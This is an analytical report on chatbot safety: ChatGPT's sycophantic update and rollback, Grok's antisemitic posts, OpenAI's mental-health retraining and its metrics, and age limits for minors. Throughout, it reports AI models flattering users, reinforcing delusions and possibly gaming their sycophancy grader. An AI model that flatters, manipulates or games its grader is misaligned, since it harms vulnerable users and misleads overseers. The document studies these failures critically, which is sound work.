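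The restored version, a March release called GG, was less sycophantic than HH but still sycophantic. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

Rolling back an update also doesn't reveal how much harm it has already done. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how much harm the April update, HH, added, because they weren't confined to the few days it was live and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

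Sycophantic replies also don't always lead to worse decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make economic choices, such as how to invest money, with or without a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with this chatbot than without one. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but didn't reverse it. The tasks were short, so the result is only weak reassurance about people who confide in a chatbot for hours every day.

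### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before launch
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and add sycophancy tests to the release process
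- measure better how well models follow its Model Spec, the document that sets out how they should behave
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paid users. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader or a similar one judged the results, some of the improvement may reflect the model learning to score well with that grader rather than becoming less sycophantic.

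An outside audit supports the direction of the change. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas. Human assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns and graded each reply. Weighted by severity, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely pushed back. The audit covered only 14 conversations for each model in the chat interface, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. When the researchers retested one API endpoint two months later, its behaviour had reversed, so audit results may soon be out of date.

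OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for ChatGPT's new default models, has sections on mental health, teenagers and hallucinations but none on sycophancy. The company may still test for sycophancy privately, but outsiders can no longer track the 2025 measurements across releases.

The same card describes a launch decision that somewhat resembles the April 2025 one. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI launched it anyway because online experiments had shown no increase in bad replies. This time the experiments did test for the harm in question, and Williams and colleagues had found that deliberately hard tests predict everyday rates poorly. The company also disclosed the decline, but not the size of the online experiments, and small experiments can miss an increase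 in a rare harm.

OpenAI has also added the replay method described in the previous section to its pre-release review. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method could estimate any property of a model's replies, except behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. Flattery should be common enough to measure this way.

Current models still fail independent sycophancy tests. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight of them in conversations with simulated users who pressed for a favoured answer. GPT-6 Astra gave in or flattered in 27.4% of 390 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 64.4%. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so these are not everyday rates. Of the failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a test with only one question would miss most of them. However, sycophancy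 does not seem to be getting worse across the industry, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend among 102 models from 17 companies.

### When users want the old model back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed all the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Surge AI, a company that evaluates models, describes a swift backlash from people who found GPT-5 stiff and robotic compared with GPT-4o. Some told OpenAI they felt they had lost a friend. For a time, paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o again, so Kirgis and colleagues could test it alongside its successor.

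The April rollback had met no such resistance, probably because HH was only a few days old. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and people had built habits and attachments around it. A model becomes harder to withdraw the longer it stays in use, which is a good reason to catch faults early.

The backlash also pressured OpenAI to make its chatbot warmer. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Also in October, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax some restrictions. Users can now choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

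Users' attachment to GPT-4o is not evidence that it was good for them. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this correlation doesn't show that ChatGPT caused them. Losing a familiar source of support can also hurt users. A company could give them notice and keep both models available for a time, but this would leave vulnerable people with the more sycophantic model for longer.

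### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced this to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that accidentally restored old instructions. These led Grok to draw on X users' posts even when they were extremist.

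The faulty code was live for 16 hours. xAI then paused Grok's public replies, though people could still use it privately, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports. xAI was also deleting Grok's inappropriate posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). xAI later removed the faulty code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

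OpenAI took about three days to make its first correction, but the two response times aren't directly comparable. Anyone on X could see Grok's posts, while ChatGPT flattered users in private conversations. Pausing a chatbot's public replies is also simpler than replacing the model behind a service that has to stay online.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes the post. The old instructions may have triggered behaviour that the model had already learned, in which case removing them would leave the tendency in place.

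The July incident was also at least the third time that year that Grok's instructions had caused problems. In February, an xAI engineer had told Grok to censor posts accusing Musk of spreading misinformation. In May, an unauthorised change made it bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company then promised to stop unauthorised prompt changes, publish the prompt and monitor Grok constantly. Two months later, bad instructions arrived through a code update, which controls on prompt editing would not necessarily cover. Grok's later problems with sexualised images don't show whether the July fix held, because they involved a different feature. Testing the fix would require sending Grok the same kinds of posts after each update and counting the antisemitic replies.

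### The system prompt as an emergency brake

Both companies changed the system prompt because they could do so within hours. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, published a comparison of ChatGPT's leaked prompts from before and after the Sunday night change. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user’s vibe" with one to engage "warmly yet honestly" and avoid "sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the old phrase had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback.

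Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about how well such instructions work. Some papers report that stating values in the prompt reduces unsafe answers, while others find that models lose track of instructions in long conversations or respond differently when the instructions are reordered. The researchers warn that relying on prompts can create a "false sense of control". They collected claims rather than pooling measured effects, so their review does not show which side is right.

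OpenAI's GPT-5 system card says that system prompts have a more limited effect than further training. Newer models may follow system prompts better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 99.99% of the time in tests where users tried to override higher-priority instructions. But resisting those attempts is a different task from judging, over a long conversation, when praise becomes flattery.

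Pulipaka and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the same models different system prompts. They measured sycophancy and "calibrated validation" failures, in which a model ignores or misrepresents what users say about their feelings, or overrides their choices. The table shows the failure rates for two models.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: validation | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: validation |
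|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

The prompt clearly changed the models' behaviour, but the accuracy-first version made them much colder. A company that measured only sycophancy would have considered that version a complete success. The third prompt avoided most of the loss of warmth, though the researchers had tuned it by hand to do well on their own test. Each conversation had only five replies, too few to show whether the instructions would keep working in conversations lasting hours.

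An engineer writing a prompt late on a Sunday night has little time to run such tests. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to show evaluators the system prompt. According to Neumann and colleagues, the code does not require developers to log changes to the prompt or evaluate the model again after a change.

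## Changing how ChatGPT answers people in distress

The April rollback removed one faulty update, but people in serious distress kept confiding in ChatGPT. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI deployed a new version of ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, trained to respond better to signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality), mania (abnormally high mood and energy), suicidal thoughts and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. On 27 October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company reported 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards.

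### From written definitions to a new model

For each problem, OpenAI first wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing what such conversations look like and which answers are desired or undesired. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, separates healthy use from signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI used the guides to train the model and to score it.

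More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated the answers of different models, or advised on the general approach. OpenAI then retrained the model. In one example OpenAI published, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The new model replies that no outside force can do this, suggests breathing and grounding exercises, and recommends talking to a friend, a doctor or the US crisis line.

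Retraining GPT-5 did not help people who were using an older model such as GPT-4o, which stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. For these users OpenAI relied on routing, which it had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) and began testing in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the system in a statement that Willison reproduced. The system checks each message separately and may send one that touches on a sensitive topic to a version of GPT-5 built for such conversations, or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The switch is temporary, and ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks.

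OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers had thought of the reminders earlier, after the company's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but were unsure how hard to push the product team. Some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed, and the suggestion was set aside until reports of severe harm arrived months later. An A/B test of the reminders would be easy to run, but OpenAI's October report includes no separate result for them.

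### Three measures of one update

To measure the effect, OpenAI estimated how often undesired answers occurred in production traffic, used another model to grade the old and new models' answers in more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and had psychiatrists and psychologists rate about 1,800 answers.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
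|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic: undesired answers, compared with GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% fewer | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |
| Automated test: share of desired answers, GPT-5 of 15 August → GPT-5 of 3 October | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Clinicians' ratings: undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o | 39% fewer (677 answers) | 52% fewer (630 answers) | 42% fewer (507 answers) |

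The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that self-harm scores rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for users who express an intention and from 80.5% to 89.0% for those who want instructions. Neither pair matches the 77% and 91% in the table, so OpenAI evidently used different tests or criteria for the two documents. The addendum shows little decline on other measures. Accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, and most other safety scores rose.

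### Why the figures differ so much

Part of the contrast comes from how the results are expressed. In the automated tests on psychosis and mania, desired answers rose from 27% to 92%, so undesired answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. By the same calculation, undesired answers fell by 61% on self-harm and 94% on emotional reliance. The three measures for psychosis and mania therefore show falls of 89%, 65% and 39%.

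The automated test probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) shows a related effect in passages where chatbots had encouraged the delusions of 18 real users. It found delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the original replies. When GPT-4o, which had written most of those replies, answered the same messages again, the figure fell to 50.3%, although nobody had improved the model. The researchers had selected passages where the chatbots behaved badly, and their replay also lacked the memory and system prompts of the original product.

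As with GPT-5's sycophancy scores, some of the gain may also come from training the model to follow the same guides that OpenAI used to grade it.

The clinicians used a different baseline, GPT-4o, but this probably explains little of the gap. If the August GPT-5 was already safer than GPT-4o, the October version should have beaten GPT-4o by more than it beat the August version. An independent study, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, compared the two older models on 28 and 29 August 2025. Researchers sent ChatGPT 79 prompts containing psychotic symptoms and 79 neutral ones, and clinicians rated the answers without knowing which version had written them. One of the researchers, Dr Jutla, told The Washington Times (2026) that the team saw no statistically meaningful difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. A study of this size could have missed a modest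 difference.

Disagreement among the clinicians may matter more. Suppose the true share of undesired answers falls by 65%, from 30% to 10.5%, and each clinician misjudges 15% of answers at random. Two such clinicians would agree about 75% of the time, as OpenAI's did, but because they would also flag some acceptable answers, they would record a fall of only 38%, from 36% to 22%. So the 39% fall that OpenAI's clinicians recorded could reflect a real fall of 65%. It could also reflect faults that the clinicians found but OpenAI's guides don't cover, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

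The production estimate is the closest of the three to users' experience, but OpenAI published the least about it. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The heise online article *ChatGPT* interpreted the announcement as meaning that more than 20% of answers still fell short, which confuses a share of the earlier failures with a share of all answers. The estimate also counts every answer that does "not fully comply" with the guides, so a clumsy reply may count as much as a dangerous one.

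This before-and-after comparison also lacks a control group. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall to both the improved model and "additional safeguards". It introduced routing and parental controls in the same weeks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the retraining alone contributed.

### How many people this concerns

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that meant 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench*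 (2026). If the shares haven't changed, the groups now number at least 700,000, 1.5 million and 1.5 million.

The three groups overlap, so they can't be added up. The weekly figures can't be multiplied by 52 either, because many of the same people return each week. Small detection errors could also distort the estimates. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users, it would produce a figure as large as the one for psychosis and mania even if there were no real cases, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives. Even a perfect count would only show how many people bring these problems to ChatGPT, and most of them may have had the problems before they used it.

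### What outside testers found in November

A few weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Common Sense Media (2025), a US group that researches and campaigns on children's use of technology, called chatbots "fundamentally unsafe" for teenagers' mental health support. It had worked with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI.

The group describes its method in *AI Risk Assessment* (2025). Testers used teen accounts where the companies offered them, with parental controls switched on for ChatGPT. The psychiatrists based the test scenarios, which covered 13 mental health conditions, on their experience with patients. Some tests consisted of one explicit message, while in others the symptoms emerged gradually, as they might with a real teenager.

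The chatbots often answered the explicit messages well, and the group says the companies have significantly improved how they handle suicide and self-harm. They did much worse in long conversations. When testers dropped hints of hallucinations, paranoia or disordered eating across several messages (the group calls these "missed breadcrumbs"), the chatbots offered physical explanations, followed a side topic or kept giving general advice.

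OpenAI had just reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI's published long-conversation test concerned users who ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide, which are far easier to recognise than an eating disorder that a teenager mentions in passing while asking about fitness. A later benchmark by the company Mpathic is consistent with this. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that in 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians, six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases.

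The two organisations also disagree about what a good answer is. Common Sense Media wants a chatbot to refer a struggling teenager to a human quickly, and it criticises replies that prolong the chat by ending with a question. OpenAI's published answer to the user who feared the aircraft recommends human help, then ends with a question about what feels most frightening. OpenAI would count that answer as a success, but Common Sense Media would probably criticise it. It is hard to say who is right without knowing whether such a question keeps people away from help or keeps them calm until they get it.

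The group's evidence also has weaknesses. Its press release gives no failure rates, so readers can't compare the result with OpenAI's. Klein (2025), in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, reports that the testing took four months, so it began well before the October update. The assessment lists ChatGPT under OpenAI's behaviour guidelines of 27 October, but it is unclear how many conversations came after that date. The group also advises teenagers to avoid chatbots for emotional support, which assumes that they would otherwise turn to somebody better, when some would talk to no one.

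In a smaller test with similar results, two British clinicians, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, posed as patients in chats with the free version of ChatGPT and found that it still missed clear warning signs, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*.

### Risk that builds up over time

A request that looks harmless alone can look alarming given what the user wrote an hour or a week earlier. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two changes OpenAI made in May 2026 to address part of this problem in conversations about suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in the same conversation and introduced "safety summaries" to carry those signs from one conversation to the next.

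A safety summary is a short factual note written by a separate model. If a user hints at suicide on Monday and asks an ambiguous question about medicines on Thursday, the note can prompt ChatGPT to withhold details and suggest support. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
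| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These figures come from OpenAI's internal tests on deliberately hard cases, and the company gave no starting rates. If the first figure means that the share of safe answers rose by 50%, it was at most 67% before, since it can't exceed 100% now. At least a third of the earlier answers in this test would then have been unsafe, less than seven months after the company had reported 95% reliability on a different set of long conversations.

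The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a novelist as suicidal for days. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries, but that comparison didn't measure how the few people with mistaken summaries fared.

Independent tests confirm that newer models respond better and that long conversations remain a problem. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of replies, against 50.3% for GPT-4o on the same messages. But adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The model that graded the replies matched human judgement only 77.9% of the time. Moore and colleagues caution that a strong score isn't evidence of clinical safety, and that replaying messages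 may understate how often the real products show these behaviours.

In 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran a much larger test, simulating more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and others of its generation, and they almost never endorsed suicide. But they would still help with fiction or farewell notes when the details suggested the user was writing about their own death. Sometimes the same reply both urged the user to seek support and supplied the troubling text, according to Axios' *Study* (2026), so a company that only counted helpline referrals would count that reply as a success.

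Because Transluce compared whole generations of models from many companies, its results can't show how much of ChatGPT's improvement came from the October update. They do make it unlikely that OpenAI's reported gains result only from how it graded its own models. It is less certain whether the gains will last. GPT-5.6 did worse on simulated self-harm conversations, but the decline didn't appear in OpenAI's online experiments, and OpenAI has said it will investigate why. In October 2026 Common Sense Media again called ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for teenagers after finding failures in five areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

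### Do better answers help people?

A better answer only helps if it changes what somebody does. Suppose 1,000 users express suicidal intent, and the update cuts the number who get an undesired answer from 100 to 35. If one in ten of the 65 users who now get a better answer calls a helpline as a result, six or seven more people get help. If none of them calls, and the old answers weren't harmful, the update has had no effect outside the chat. OpenAI's October report gives neither the number of bad answers nor the share of users who follow the advice.

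A chatbot's answers may influence what people do. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, and an experiment in which people seldom adopted badly justified moral advice. Neither finding concerns people in crisis, who may be more suggestible than study volunteers or less able to act on any advice.

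No study appears to have tracked how ChatGPT users fared through the October changes. The closest outcome studies are of other products. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot designed for mental health to 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, which are large changes. But the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may be regression to the mean. At least one of the researchers is also affiliated with the company Slingshot AI.

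A controlled trial was less encouraging. It randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the trial, also describes a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them volunteered that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. But a survey of current users can't include anyone who died, or show what the thirty would have done without the app.

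The rate of harm is just as hard to estimate. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of whom came from a support group. Such a sample can be used to study in detail how spirals develop, but not to estimate how common they are. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the existing case reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports that a review of 119 papers on mental health harms found the frequency and impact of faults such as sycophancy remain unclear.

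Scoring answers one at a time can also miss a harm entirely. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who lose sleep, withdraw from other people or use a chatbot compulsively even though no single message is unsafe. If a user stayed up all night talking to ChatGPT and every reply was kind and sensible, every reply would pass OpenAI's tests for psychosis and self-harm. The guide to emotional reliance is meant to catch some of this, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the new model still faltered with people who felt addicted to chatbots when the MIT lab tested it.

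Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives who later died by suicide, and Florida has also sued OpenAI. Both companies deny the families' allegations, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*. Even a verdict for a family would concern only one person's conversations, so it wouldn't show whether the October update reduced deaths among other users.

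OpenAI could have learned more by releasing the routing system in stages and surveying consenting users with and without it a few weeks later. The survey could have asked whether they had contacted a doctor, a friend or a helpline. This would have measured something users did after closing the app, although suicides would be too rare to compare in such a survey and the people most at risk might not reply.

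## Limiting what minors can do with chatbots

OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT to respond better to distress changed its answers for users of every age. Some companies have set limits for minors only. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, and OpenAI now runs a restricted version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Such limits can only work if the company knows which users are minors, and many minors have a reason to lie about their age.

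### Five steps from an account to a parent

Getting a parent's help to a teenager in danger takes five steps. The company estimates the user's age or verifies it, for example with an identity document. It assigns the restricted version. Its software detects a dangerous conversation, an alert reaches a parent, and the parent responds in time. Suppose 1,000 teenagers each have one dangerous conversation, and the steps succeed at these invented rates:

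| Step | Success rate | Teenagers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Company recognises a minor | 80% | 800 |
| Company assigns the restricted version | 95% | 760 |
| Software detects the danger | 70% | 532 |
| Alert reaches a parent | 50% | 266 |
| Parent responds in time | 60% | 160 |

Every rate is at least 50%, but only 16% of the teenagers get help from a parent. Raising the second rate to 100% would help only 8 more teenagers, while raising the fourth to 100% would help about 160 more.

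Each rate applies only to teenagers who got through the earlier steps. A test that starts with a correctly registered account linked to a parent therefore doesn't account for teenagers who register with a false age. The rates may also be related, since a teenager who gives a false birth year is probably less likely to accept a parent's invitation to link accounts.

A ban needs only the first two steps, so at these rates it would keep 760 of the 1,000 off the service. But if half of those 760 moved to another chatbot, only 380 would have stopped using chatbots, and some of them might have lost their only confidant.

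Age-estimation software also misclassifies some adults. Suppose a tenth of users are minors, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. Among 1,000 users, it would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people in the teenage version would be adults. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* asks how people can contest a wrong classification. OpenAI lets adult ChatGPT users prove their age through an outside identity service, but they have to give up some privacy to correct the company's mistake.

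### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would limit under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then end their access to it entirely by 25 November. In open-ended chat, a user and a character can talk about anything for as long as the user likes. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.

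No public figures appear to show how many teenagers stopped chatting, gave a false age or moved to a rival, and no study seems to have followed how they fared. Chat time on accounts registered to minors would be a misleading measure, because it has to fall to zero once Character.AI blocks them, even if every teenager opens a new account as an adult. The company could check for this by looking for a jump in new accounts registered to adults around the deadline, especially ones that are inactive during school hours.

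Researchers could use the age limit to study its effects on teenagers. Users who turned 18 just before the deadline kept their access, while those who turned 18 a few months later temporarily lost it. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, so researchers could compare their sleep, loneliness and use of other chatbots. They would have to verify participants' ages independently, and the results would be weak evidence of the effects on 13-year-olds.

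Character.AI's finances don't show the effect of the ban either. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It had spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems. The company also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, so a change in revenue over those months could not be attributed to the ban alone.

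The ban's future depends partly on a sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company says it will wind the platform down if it finds no suitable buyer. Bot Mutiny reports that dozens of state attorneys general have told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. According to Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (November 2026), a bankruptcy filing includes a sexual exchange between a researcher posing as a 12-year-old and a character presented as 21. That exchange is evidence that the ban is ineffective only if it took place after the ban began.

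### From parental controls to ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI let teenagers keep chatting but restricted the content. Under the controls described in *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025), a parent invited a teenager to link accounts, and the teenager had to accept. Linked accounts received extra protection from graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Parents could also set quiet hours or turn off features such as voice and memory, but they could not read the chats.

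The controls included alerts to parents. When the software detected a possible risk of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviewed the case. If they saw signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacted the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The company accepted that it would sometimes alarm parents needlessly and admitted that its guardrails "can be bypassed".

At first, these protections reached only families who had linked their accounts. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would predict users' ages from signals such as account age, times of use and conversation topics. On 18 August, it announced a fuller version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the system automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if it estimates that they are under 18.

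The teenage version uses the same model as ordinary ChatGPT, with different settings, prompts, classifiers and features. Fortune (2026) reports that it is meant to be safe even without parental controls. But alerts require a linked account, so a teenager who never accepts a parent's invitation gets the content limits without the alerts.

### The first outside tests

The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's parental controls in November 2025 with a simulated teen account. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* reports weaknesses in age checks, delays before settings took effect, exposure to risky content, and purchases made within chats. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes FOSI calling the protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content". The test used only one account and came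 before age prediction and the teenage version.

In October, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers, partly because alerts to parents about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late. In November its testers waited from 24 to more than 48 hours, and sometimes no alert came, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Human review may explain part of the delay and presumably prevents some false alarms, but a parent who learns of a suicidal message two days later may be too late to help.

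### Who ran the October 2026 audit

The most thorough test of ChatGPT's teenage version is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that also tests products. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI agreed to support a joint California ballot measure on children's AI safety instead of their competing proposals. OpenAI had also consulted the group on its parental controls.

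The Youth AI Safety Institute states in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that its funders include makers of some of the products it tests, though it says it controls its own findings. These ties could bias it in either direction, because a campaigning group benefits from alarming results and a partner may not want to embarrass its ally. The audit rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, so the partnership evidently did not secure a favorable rating. The audit's published counts are more useful than its rating because readers can check the conclusions drawn from them.

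Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and half between 25 August and 28 September. They repeated the same prompts on similar accounts after the launch, which is better than comparing two different tests. But the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods. Comparing the change in responses with the change on adult accounts over the same periods would have helped to separate the effect of the teenage version from that of a new model.

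### Does ChatGPT notice a teenager?

Most of the test accounts gave a teenage age at registration, so the institute tested age prediction with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned middle-school homework, locker combinations and starting puberty, and some said outright that they were 13.

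ChatGPT never moved these accounts to the teenage version. In some replies it correctly stated that the user was 13, but it did not add protections or ask for proof of age. A parent who saw such a reply might reasonably assume the protections were on.

OpenAI's predictions rely partly on how people use an account over time, so the system might have done better in a longer test than it did with these new accounts. But that hardly excuses ignoring a user who says they are 13. A test with a few invented users also can't measure what share of real teenagers the system misses. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked OpenAI in August how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. They also asked for the number of linked accounts, the delay before alerts arrive and the rate of missed alerts.

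### Do alerts reach parents?

To test the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account. Testers played four characters:

- Amara, 14, who was suicidal after a breakup and lived with an abusive father
- Priya, 13, who had harmed herself since she was 10 and asked how to do it more severely
- Vivian, 17, who was restricting her food after earlier residential treatment
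- Elise, 16, who was purging and hiding it from her family

The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and each contained explicit disclosures. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but the institute received no alerts.

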